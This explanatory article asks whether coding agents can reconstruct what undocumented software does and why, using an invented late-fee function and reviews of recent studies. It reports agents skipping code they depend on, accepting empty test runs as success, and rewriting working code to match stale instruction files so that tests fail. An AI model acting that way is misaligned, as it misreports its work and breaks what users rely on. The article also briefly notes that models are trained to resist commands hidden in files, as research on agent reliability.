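# Can LLM agents reconstruct how undocumented software works from its source code?

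## What is there to recover when software has no documentation?

Software documentation is the text that explains a program to people, including manuals, design notes, comments in the code, and records of why a team chose one approach over another. A lot of working software has little of it. Teams skip it to meet deadlines or don't update it when they change the program, and the people who could explain the program take other jobs. Anyone who later has to repair, extend or replace such a program starts from its source code, the instructions that programmers write and computers carry out.

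More and more often, a coding agent does that reading. A coding agent is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own the model only produces text, but in a coding agent it works in a loop, choosing an action such as searching files, reading code or running a command, getting the result, and choosing again. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists compilers, debuggers and version control systems (which store a project's past states) among the agents' usual tools. Willison, a programmer who writes about these agents, says an agent typically writes some code, runs it, inspects the errors and tries again until it reaches a loosely defined finishing point.

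The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, so every result for an agent depends on both the model and the harness. The agent works on a repository, the folder of source files, tests, configuration and documents that makes up a software project.

### A late fee that nobody explained

Take an invented billing program with no documentation. One of its functions (a function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) looks like this:

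```python
def late_fee(balance, days_late):
    if days_late > 30:
        return balance * 0.015
    return 0
```

The fee is 1.5% of the balance when payment is more than 30 days late, and nothing otherwise. A reader can work out that a customer who owes 200 is charged no fee on day 30 and 3.00 on day 31, and can confirm this by running the function. The program's *actual behaviour* is what it does when it runs on a given input. A reader can also work out unusual cases from the source, such as a customer who is 200 in credit, whose balance of −200 gives a fee of −3.00 on day 31.

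*Intended behaviour* is what the program's owners or maintainers want it to do. If the company's contract says the fee applies "from the thirtieth day", the comparison should have been "30 or more", and every customer who paid on day 30 was wrongly not charged. If the contract says "after thirty days", the code is right. A company with either contract could have these same four lines, so a reader can't tell from the code alone which contract applies.

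Another thing to recover is the *rationale*, the reason someone chose a design or a rule. The 1.5% fee could be a legal ceiling, a figure from a competitor's price list, a concession to one large customer, or a guess that nobody revisited. The difference matters to anyone who wants to raise the fee, because a guess is easier to change than a legal ceiling.

The reasons behind a design can be lost within weeks. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that, by week eight of a course, could hardly make a simple change without breaking something elsewhere. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into it with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down. Storey calls missing goals, constraints and reasons "intent debt" and advises recording them when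 decisions are made, since recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. AI-written code may make this worse. *Agentic Programming* (Fowler, 2026) distinguishes agentic programming, where people still review what the agent writes, from "vibe coding", where they never look at the code. In a vibe-coded billing system, perhaps no one ever knew why a fee starts where it does.

### How far the code settles behaviour

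There are theoretical limits even on recovering what a program actually does. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to practically all interesting questions about what programs output. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) shows the connection with a short argument that also applies to the late fee. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a variable keeps the same value, and it analyses a program that sets the fee rate to 1.5%, simulates some other program, and changes the rate to 2% if the simulation ever finishes. The rate stays constant exactly when the other program runs forever, so the tool would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

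The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it is still possible to be right about a particular one, and a function with one comparison and no loops is easy to analyze. Analysis tools report "maybe" when they cannot be sure, and Møller and Schwartzbach point out that this often gives useful answers for most realistic programs. Even a tiny program can be hard to analyze, though. One of Møller and Schwartzbach's examples takes three whole numbers and checks whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether any input would make it output "true" was an open question from 1954 to 2019, and the answer took more than a million hours of computing, but billing software seldom depends on that sort of arithmetic.

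Language models do well at judging whether a program stops, a question Turing proved undecidable in general. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested several models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 verification competition, asking whether each one stops on all inputs. It sampled ten answers per program and accepted a verdict only if the answers did not conflict. The competition's scoring gives 2 points for correctly saying that a program stops and deducts 32 for saying so wrongly. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only the winning specialist tool, PROTON. But for a program that can run forever, the model also had to describe the endless path in a form that a checker could verify, and only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of this kind came with a description that passed. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer. Both models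 date from 2025 and have since had stronger successors, but the gap between a correct answer and a proof is a reason to run the code as well as read it.

Usually the obstacle is that part of a program's behaviour depends on things outside the repository. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, lists configuration settings, database contents and the state of other devices among the things that can affect a program's output. If the billing program read its 30 from a database table, you couldn't even tell from the source code alone what a customer pays on day 31.

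### Where evidence of intent can lie

For intended behaviour and rationale, a reader has to look for traces that people left around the code, or ask the people.

| Place to look | What it might hold for the late fee | What that would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Names | `late_fee`, `days_late` | A penalty for lateness, as opposed to interest on a loan |
| Types (declared kinds of value) | A balance type that excludes negative numbers | Nobody meant the function to handle customers in credit |
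| Tests (code that runs the program and checks the result) | A check that day 30 costs 0 | Someone chose the boundary, or copied it from the program's output |
| Callers (other code that uses the function) | A job that applies the fee every month | The 1.5% is a monthly rate, about 18% a year |
| Error messages | "No fee applies before day 31" | Someone described the rule to users in the same way |
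| Referenced standards | A comment that cites a consumer credit law | The rate may be a legal ceiling |
| Change history | An edit from "30 or more" to "more than 30", with a note about complaints | The boundary is deliberate |
| People | The billing manager | A direct answer, if the manager remembers |

These clues are not always independent. A programmer who misread the contract could have put the same misreading into the comparison, the names, the test and the error message, and those four clues would then be worth about as much as one. A law or a manager's memory comes from outside the repository, so it can contradict the code even when everything in the repository is consistent. Names may also be losing some of their value as evidence. Storey observes that before people relied on generative AI, source code often captured human intent through naming and design, and that teams may now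 have to write their intent down deliberately.

### Who decides that an output is wrong?

The missing piece is what software testers call a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an observed output is right or wrong. The difficulty of getting one is the *test oracle problem*. Generating inputs is comparatively easy. A machine can call the late-fee function with a million balances and dates, but the outputs alone don't show which fees the company would consider wrong.

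Barr and colleagues write *D* for an oracle that accepts or rejects a piece of observed behaviour *a*, and *G* for an ideal "ground truth" that always gives the right answer but that nobody has outside trivial cases. The oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*. An oracle that rejects only crashes is complete as long as a crash is never the right outcome, but it is far from sound, because it would accept a fee of −3.00 or of three million. Oracles of this kind are popular because nobody has to specify that a crash is bad. Barr and colleagues conclude that when no better automatic oracle is available, the last source of information is a person who knows the informal expectations for the software.

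The definition of "bug" has the same dependence. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can find bugs without a bug report, defines a bug as behaviour that diverges from the software's expected behaviour, and calls it discoverable when the repository alone is enough to infer what is expected. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) vocabulary standard similarly defines an "anomaly" as a condition that deviates from expectations, which can come from specifications, design documents, user documents, standards, or "someone's perceptions or experiences". A bug is therefore a mismatch between actual and expected behaviour, and the code supplies only the actual behaviour, so whether a zero fee on day 30 is a bug depends on the contract.

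A tempting shortcut is to let the code supply both. An agent runs the function, sees 0 for day 30, and writes a test that expects 0. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, ask of each oracle what one would point to when defending its verdict, and find seven possible answers:

- a specification (a statement of intended behaviour made independently of the code);
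- the current code or its existing tests;
- a separate implementation;
- an earlier version of the program;
- the language model's own general knowledge;
- criteria that a person supplies;
- plain signs of failure such as a crash.

An oracle based on the current code will detect a later edit that changes the fee, but not a fee that was wrong from the start. Just over half of the studies reach their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal present their view of which sources deserve more trust as a conceptual claim, not a measurement, and they grant that a bad specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program.

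Asking people does not always produce a single answer either. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the usual assumption of a single ground truth unreasonable, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. The sales team and the legal team may disagree about day 30. People also often have not noticed that there is anything to decide. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so tools should use the user's attention well. His example is TiCoder, a system that picks inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written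 code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This approach needs someone who can answer the questions, and for old undocumented software that person may have left years ago.

### Naur's argument

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are by-products. He called this knowledge a "theory", following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of the billing system could say which part of the business each line corresponds to and why the line is written as it is. The programmer would also see how to fit in a new requirement, such as a longer grace period for hospitals. Naur thought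 reading could never be enough to acquire this knowledge, because documents cannot fully convey it. The knowledge depends on recognising that one situation is similar to another, and he thought this ability, like recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine, could not be turned into rules.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into something a computer can run. Group A had built one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B received the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have wrecked the design. Group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group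 A's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to throw the old code away and start again.

Two cases from personal experience, the second involving a monitoring system of some 200,000 lines, are too little evidence for a claim that strong. Naur softens it a few lines later, warning that revival is costly and "may lead to a revived theory that differs" from the original. This weaker claim is harder to dismiss. It also concerns design and purpose much more than behaviour. Group B had trouble working out how to extend the compiler, but Naur reports no difficulty in finding out what it did.

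The best reply comes from watching agents work. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, an undated essay that mentions GPT-5.4, Goedecke agrees with Naur that the theory is what matters and argues that agents build one. Their logs show them guessing how a system works, testing the guess, and revising it, and Goedecke does not believe anything could debug a million-line codebase without building a theory. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from inside the models. It reports that simple classifiers, using only a model's internal activity, could recover properties of the program the agent was editing and of versions it had not yet written. Naur's point about rules may also apply less to language models than to the software of 1985, because a model learns similarities from examples without anyone writing down the criteria.

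Not everyone accepts this. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, denies that language models have a theory in Ryle's sense. codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, takes a position in between, arguing that a program passes on part of its theory as traces. Language models are unusually good at following these traces, but without the theory itself they tend to extend the program in odd ways. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's view that the theory lives in programmers' minds. It argues that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to live outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it. That is sensible advice for new software, as is the case in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) for conveying a program's theory in good prose. Neither helps much with an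 old billing system whose programmers put a formula in the code but never recorded the reason for it.

Goedecke concedes that agents have to rebuild their theory from scratch in every session, and leaves open whether they can do it for really unusual programs. For ordinary programs, his reply seems right to me about behaviour and much of the design, because an agent can check its guesses about these against the program. An agent that reads the late-fee function, its callers and its tests, and runs them, could plausibly learn enough to change the fee without breaking the bills. It could also settle on a sensible but entirely wrong explanation for the 1.5%, and no experiment on the program would reveal the mistake.

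## How does an agent work out what unfamiliar code does?

Suppose the late-fee function is in a billing system of 600 files, and someone asks a coding agent when the system charges late fees. The agent starts with the question, the harness's instructions and access to the folder, and it has to fetch anything else it needs.

### From a list of files to an answer

An agent will often list the files first. Folder names such as `billing`, `jobs` and `legacy` give it a rough idea of how the code is organized. It then searches the code, usually with a tool that matches exact text, so the model has to guess which words the programmers might have used. If they called a late fee a surcharge, a search for "late fee" finds nothing and the model has to try another word. A match comes back as a file name and a line number, and the agent opens the file there.

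Reading `late_fee` on its own suggests that the fee starts after 30 days of lateness. But other code supplies `days_late`, so a careful agent searches for the function's callers and follows the imports (the lines at the top of a file that name the other files it uses) to see where the number comes from. It might find a monthly job that counts from the statement date instead of the due date. In that case `days_late` is a misleading name, and if customers have 14 days to pay, the fee starts when they are 17 days late.

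The model can now check its guess by looking for anything that would contradict it, such as a second caller, a setting that overrides the rate or a test with a different expected fee, and by running the code. Nothing in the repository shows when the agent has read enough, so the model has to decide when to stop unless it first hits a limit in the harness.

Agents often act before they have read enough of the code. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) inspected agents' work by hand and found them completing functions without reading the other files those functions depend on, and removing the wrong file because they had skipped the imports. In the billing system, an agent that stopped at `late_fee` would answer "30 days late", which is wrong but fits every name it has seen.

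A check can also test nothing and still appear to succeed. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, planted a small bug in pyflow, a program that analyses other programs, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix it. The agent needed one search, one read and one edit. But the project's instruction file, which the harness loads at the start of every session, still listed a test folder that the maintainers had moved in July 2026, so the documented test command ran no tests. The agent had also piped the output through a command that shortens it, and the shell reported success. The agent got a real check on its third attempt. With the outdated command in the file, the first check ran no tests in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, although the agents still fixed the bug nearly every time. An empty check is a greater risk when an agent only has to explain a program, because no failing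 test will expose a wrong explanation.

### Recorded explorations

In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) recorded 408 runs of an agent that could read code but not run or change it. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B on six open-source projects, including Requests, a 29-file library for web requests, and TensorZero, a system of 438 files and 149,755 lines. The agent had to describe a project's architecture, trace how a feature works, review the code for risks, or infer unwritten architectural requirements.

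In the 384 main runs, 80.1% of tool calls either fetched a file's outline or read a range of its lines. The agents concentrated on a few central files and left large parts of the projects unread. GPT-4o tended to read neighbouring passages closely, while Qwen skimmed. The same model could take different routes through the files on different runs of the same task, though Zhuo and Liu describe the resulting conclusions as comparable. When limited to 12 turns, the agents read much less and the quality of their conclusions stayed largely the same, but they got worse at judging when they had seen enough.

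This agreement between runs is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Language models graded the conclusions, and all four models had probably seen well-known projects such as Flask and scikit-learn in training, so some of the agreement could come from remembering the same code. The graders also scored how much each step relied on what the agent had seen in the repository rather than on prior knowledge. Steps that followed a reference from one piece of code to another scored 0.827 out of 1, while requests for a file's outline scored 0.464. Inferring unwritten requirements, the task most like recovering an undocumented design, relied on prior knowledge more than the other three tasks did. Telling the agents to treat prior knowledge as a weak hint barely changed where they looked.

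Reading more files did not fix this. In 24 further runs with GPT-4.1, other models judged the agent's progress and could send its conclusions back. The agent took 2.5 times as many turns and visited 3.4 times as many files. But it spent much of the extra time trying to finish, and the code supported its conclusions less well than in the earlier runs.

### Working from a selection of the code

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. The window has to hold the harness's instructions, the question, every file the agent has opened, every search result and the model's own earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, has a window of a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 100,000 lines of code, so TensorZero would not fit, and plenty of business software is larger. Filling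 the window is also slow and expensive. As *Semantic Navigation for Issue Localization in Code Repository* (2026) points out, only a small part of a repository matters for any one problem, so an agent has to narrow its search before it can reason about the code.

An agent cannot use files it hasn't opened to correct its guess about what the code does. For example, if it never opens a file in `legacy` that charges corporate customers a different late fee under the name "adjustment", its account of late fees can be coherent and well supported by the files it read, but incomplete.

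Long tasks also lose information when the context window fills up, because the harness will commonly have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary instead of the original text. A summary of the billing exploration might be "late fee: 1.5% after 30 days", which leaves out the statement date, the exact comparison ("more than 30") and the negative fee for customers in credit. It also leaves out how the agent knew each thing. If the agent read the rate in the code but only assumed that no other job charges fees, the summary won't show the difference, and the agent has to reopen the files to find out. In Zhuo and Liu's runs, agents relied most on prior knowledge when writing working notes and conclusions about what they had understood, and those notes and conclusions are the parts most likely to survive into a summary.

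### Theory of Code Space

Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, tested what agents believe about a codebase while they are still exploring it. A generator wrote three Python codebases of 27 to 30 files, each a pipeline of processing stages. It also produced the correct map of how the files depend on one another, so Sapunov could score an agent's beliefs exactly. The stage files had uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`, and there was no separate documentation. About a third of the dependencies did not appear in any import line, and some of these ran through a settings file that listed which stages to load.

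An agent had 20 actions. It could list a folder, open a file, search for text (which returned only locations), inspect the description of one function or class, or stop. After every three actions, the harness prompted it to write out its current map: the files, their purposes and dependencies, and any rules the design followed. Writing the map didn't count as an action. The main score, F1, combines precision (here, the share of reported dependencies that exist) and recall (the share of existing dependencies the agent reported) into one number from 0 to 1.

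At mapping the dependencies in a codebase, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.664. A simple script that read the settings files and followed imports scored 0.577, and all four Gemini models scored lower, from 0.147 to 0.470. Claude's map had almost no errors but was only half complete, with precision of 0.983 and recall of 0.502. Both leading models found every link that ran through the settings file, which are easy to miss, but each reported only about 15% of the dependencies created when one file calls functions in another. Models got no credit for a correct relationship in the wrong format.

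Sapunov also tested whether agents do better exploring the code or receiving all the files at once. GPT-5.3-Codex did better exploring, scoring 0.676 against 0.457, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with all the files, scoring 0.696 against 0.469. Sapunov attributes GPT's lower score with all the files to information overload. Thirty small files are far too few to fill a modern context window, so if that is right, a model can lose track of code well before it runs out of room. Gemini seems to have trouble choosing what to read, since it also beat its exploring score when the choices were made for it. It scored 0.641 when the harness picked the best-connected files and 0.561 when it replayed the record of an earlier exploration.

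The repeated maps show that models can lose correct information when they restate what they know. Gemini 2.5 Pro built a reasonable map, then dropped 12 correct dependencies from it in a single rewrite. Gemini 3 Flash tended to report only the three to five components it had looked at most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, lost no correct dependencies. These losses happened while the earlier maps were still in the context, and a harness that replaces the conversation with a summary would have removed those maps. Keeping notes helped GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.676 with its earlier maps in view and 0.538 when it wrote only a final map. It scored 0.464 when it wrote maps along the way and the harness removed them.

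These scores depend heavily on how Sapunov asked the questions. With the same models and codebases, a clearer request for the map raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.141 and GPT-5.3-Codex's by 0.113, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by at most 0.025. Gemini's gain is larger than the gap between the best model and the simple script. The effect was larger still for design rules, such as "this file must not import that one". Every model scored zero on these until Sapunov defined the fields and gave worked examples, after which the best reached 0.778, but only with lenient matching. A low score can therefore mean that the agent did not understand either the code or the answer format.

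Each model also made only one run per codebase. In a gonzoml post about the benchmark, *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, Sapunov lists what remains untested, including outdated documents, code that changes during exploration, and real codebases, which can be 10 to 100 times larger. The design rules were also easier to recover than many real ones, because the generator left evidence of each rule in a test, a structural pattern or a description. The 1.5% in the billing program may have no such evidence.

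### Names and comments as clues

Sapunov's file names gave no clue to what the code did. In ordinary code, names and comments guide where a model looks and what it guesses the code does. Several experiments have changed them to see how much a model depends on them.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in Python code without changing what the code did. When GPT-4o was given a class (a bundle of related functions and data) that implemented Minesweeper, it described the game with the original names in place, but without them it narrated line by line what happened to a grid and never mentioned a game. Across a collection of such classes, the average score for its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, as graded by GPT-4o itself. DeepSeek V3's score fell least, from 87.7 to 76.7, and the drops for Qwen3-Coder 480B and Llama 4 Maverick were in between.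 Summaries of solutions to programming puzzles hardly suffered, because the method in a puzzle solution is often recognisable from its structure. Business rules lack such recognisable structure. For example, code that multiplies a balance by 0.015 after 30 days could be calculating a late fee, a loyalty bonus or interest.

Names affect how accurately models predict what a function returns for a particular input, even though they don't change the result. In the same experiments, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on complex classes fell from 90.0% to 69.3% when the new names looked nearly identical to one another. Names matter partly because familiar ones can trigger an answer from memory. With the original names, GPT-4o gave the puzzle's original published output 13 times after the researchers had changed the input. With replaced names, it did so two to five times.

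False comments can lower a model's score more than uninformative names do. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that answered directly, without working through the code first. Replacing names with placeholders lowered scores by about 5 percentage points on average, and by about 8 where the original names had been meaningful. False comments lowered them by about 13. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, some of which reason at length before they answer. Some of its results are below, with changes given relative to the score on the original code.

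| Model | Correct on original code | Change after renaming and restructuring | Change after adding false comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | −12.5% | −21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | −12.8% | −30.5% |

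GPT-5's results show that a strong model can ignore false comments when it works through a function step by step. But the model was given single functions and asked to trace them. An agent exploring 600 files will not trace every function it comes across.

Small models do much worse when a name or comment contradicts the code. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 on 45 short functions with such conflicts, for instance "odd" where the code tests for even numbers. Accuracy was 39.7 points lower on average than for matching versions, and many of the wrong answers followed the misleading word. The drop is probably an overestimate for code in general, since the researchers kept only functions that misled at least one of the models.

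Their scoring also shows why a misleading word is hard to classify. They marked an answer correct if it matched what the code does. In half of the conflicts, they had left the words alone and changed the code, as a programmer does when introducing a bug. A model that followed the name in those cases was wrong about what the code did, but it may have been right about what the function was meant to do.

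Accurate comments help models write code. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that a block of correct comments from a stronger model raised a weaker model's success rate by 17.2% on average, while comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. The number of comments seems to matter less. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) removed redundant comments and found that these comments did not explain why agents spent less effort on tidy code than on messy code.

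Agents that work on whole repositories depend on names as well. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from popular Python projects. They reworded the reports, rearranged and rewrote code, and replaced the projects' names throughout, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The share of bugs that agents fixed fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and of the four changes, the new names did the most harm. The agents also took more actions, and more than four-fifths of the extra ones went on exploration. On bug reports newer than the models, the same disguise made the agents work longer but left their success rate unchanged. Much of the original drop therefore probably occurred because the models could no longer use their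 memory of famous projects. The results on newer reports are the better guide to a private billing system, which a model has never seen, and they suggest that an agent can work with unfamiliar names if it has time to search.

### A scrambled program with false names

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gives a first-hand account, dated 22 March to 5 April 2026, of having Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct programs from hard-to-read source code. One program was a simulation that lays out a network diagram by making its points repel each other. Guzmán Lorenzo had given its variables false names, such as `attraction` for the strength of the repulsion.

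When the code was readable, the model caught the false names, for example by following the plus and minus signs in the formulas. Guzmán Lorenzo then scrambled the program with a tool that encodes its text and rearranges its steps, as companies sometimes do to protect code they ship. When asked to restore a readable version, the model used the false names in all eight ordinary attempts, and in all five with a second program, a route finder. It had often understood the code, though. In 15 of the 17 answers that Guzmán Lorenzo checked by hand, the model described the operation correctly next to the wrong name, with a comment about repulsion beside a variable called `attraction`, for instance.

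Telling the model to check every name against the mathematics made no difference in 12 attempts, even with a warning that the names might be deliberately false. Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better, with the model keeping the false names in one attempt in five for the simulation and in none for the route finder. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that a request to restore code may lead the model to treat the old names as a text to translate.

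The repeated attempts prompted the model directly, without an agent's tools. Guzmán Lorenzo designed, ran and scored them alone, and knew the correct names in advance. Someone reconstructing a real undocumented tool this way wouldn't have the correct names to compare against, and could easily accept the model's names without checking them.

### When an old instruction contradicts the code

Stale project instructions influence agents even more than names do. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. They had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in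 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the projects' tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how text reaches the model. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions but code as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output less authority so that commands hidden in a file cannot hijack the agent. When one added sentence told the agent to follow the existing code over conflicting documentation and to report each conflict, the share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%.

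Whether agents follow outdated instructions depends on the task. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 cases but never used an outdated code location that their tasks did not require. No agent corrected the instruction file, even after working around the error, so the next session would start with the same wrong information.

### Old systems whose names have drifted

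Old software probably mixes accurate and misleading names, unlike the code in most of these experiments. Chen and colleagues replaced names consistently, so an agent could learn the new vocabulary as it read. In a billing system that people have patched for 20 years, `balance` may still mean the balance, while `days_late` counts days from the statement and `temp_charge` is the permanent corporate fee. The accurate names give an agent good reason to trust the misleading ones. An agent also uses names to decide what to search for, so it may never open the file that contains `temp_charge`.

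An agent can work out what code actually does by tracing values to where the program computes them, and its user can ask which lines support each claim. Guzmán Lorenzo's results suggest that telling a model to be careful about names is not enough. A simple test is to give the agent a copy of the function with neutral names and ask again. If its description of `late_fee` changes to "a 1.5% charge after 30 days from some date", the word "late" came from the name.

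An agent working out what code was intended to do should keep the names, since they may be the only surviving record of what someone wanted. An instruction to follow the code, like Xu and Wu's, is useful here mainly because it also makes the agent report each mismatch between a name and the code. With `days_late`, either the name or the count from the statement date could be wrong, and the billing manager is the person to ask.

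## How well do agents explain a codebase stripped of its documentation?

The experiments on names and comments changed one kind of clue at a time. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, removed nearly all the explanatory text from ten well-known Python projects and then had agents answer questions about them. The projects range from seaborn, a plotting library with 151 Python files, to Django, a framework for building websites, with 2,894.

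A script deleted the comments, the docstrings (descriptions at the top of a file, class or function), the documentation files and the change history. It kept all the executable code, including tests, names, declared types and error messages.

Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each answered the questions with no repository, with the stripped code, and with the full repository. With a repository, they had up to 60 turns to list folders, read files and search, but couldn't run anything. The score with no repository measures how well a model does from memory and guesswork.

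Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the questions. It took a passage of documentation as a topic, explored the code, wrote a reference answer, and then wrote a short question to fit that answer, along with a list of key points. This produced 528 questions that an agent should be able to answer from the code alone. For another 100 questions, the model wrote the reference answers from the documentation without looking at the code.

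### Scores with and without documentation

GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, and specificity (whether the answer names particular files and functions). The score is the sum of the three grades divided by 15.

Suppose an agent is asked when the billing system charges late fees. It names `late_fee`, its file and the monthly job that calls it, but says that the 30-day period starts on the due date, when it starts on the statement date. A grader might give the answer 3 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 5 for specificity, a total of 11/15, or 0.73, which is high for an answer that would mislead a customer. All four models averaged at least 4.78 out of 5 for specificity once they had a repository, so that third of the score did little to separate good answers from bad ones.

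The table gives the average over the four models.

| Questions | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 that need documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Reading the code made by far the biggest difference. DeepSeek, which scored lowest without a repository, went from 0.442 to 0.892 on the 528 questions. Gemini reached only 0.772, and did slightly worse with documentation (0.755). Zhang and colleagues suspect that Gemini used up turns on documentation files that didn't cover those questions.

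On the 100 questions that need documentation, agents scored 0.071 higher when they had it. This gap looks smaller than it is because the scoring formula includes specificity, which was already near its maximum. Recalculating from the published averages without specificity gives a gap of about 0.107. Most of the improvement was in completeness, because the documentation contains caveats, unusual cases and design choices that agents missed when they had only the code.

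### What the "why" questions leave out

A quarter of the 528 questions ask why something is the way it is. Zhang and colleagues expected these to suffer most from the loss of documentation, but the agents scored 0.837 on them with stripped code and 0.840 with the full codebase. These scores don't necessarily show that agents can recover a design's rationale from code.

The way the benchmark was built rules out that conclusion. Before each of the 528 reference answers was added, another model call checked its claims against the stripped code and deleted any that the code did not support. The instructions for what to delete included design rationale from docstrings and statements of purpose from README files. Any reason found only in the documentation was therefore removed from the reference answers before an agent saw the questions.

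One of the surviving "why" questions is why a Django tool that writes code for geographic data splits its work between a public function and a private one that produces the output line by line. The reference answer is that a command elsewhere in Django calls the private function directly so that it can add more lines before joining them. An agent can find that by reading that command's code. In the billing system, a comparable question would be why `late_fee` returns 0 instead of nothing, and the answer might be that the monthly job adds the result to a total. If the documentation said that the 1.5% was a legal ceiling, the filter would have deleted that claim.

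Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tiny gap on the 528 questions is partly self-confirming. The 100 questions are better evidence about missing documentation, but they report scores by question type only for the 528, so they give no separate score for rationale that people had written down.

Other features of the design probably make the scores flattering as a guide to undocumented business software:

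- The questions come from well-documented parts of well-documented projects, which may also be the parts with the clearest code.
- The script kept the original names, and a name like `validate_email_format` is close to documentation. On a similar set of questions, Chen and colleagues found that replacing a project's names cost GPT-5.4-mini about 4 points out of 100 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash less than half a point.
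- No person checked the reference answers or the grades. An automatic check against the documentation found minor discrepancies in 61.6% of the answers and let them through.

Claude both wrote the answers and was one of the models tested, but this seems to matter less because DeepSeek, which had no part in writing them, did as well on the stripped code (0.892 to Claude's 0.891).

### How much do the models already know?

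Half marks is a high score for models that saw no code. Some of it comes from general knowledge and good guessing, but these famous projects were probably also in the models' training data.

Without a repository, the models did better on questions drawn from documentation (0.629) than on those drawn from code (0.500). Zhang and colleagues infer that models remember usage and design reasons better than implementation details. Among the 528 questions, "why" questions scored highest without a repository, at 0.536. So a model may well know the reason for a design in Django because someone explained it on the web, but no such explanation exists for the late fee.

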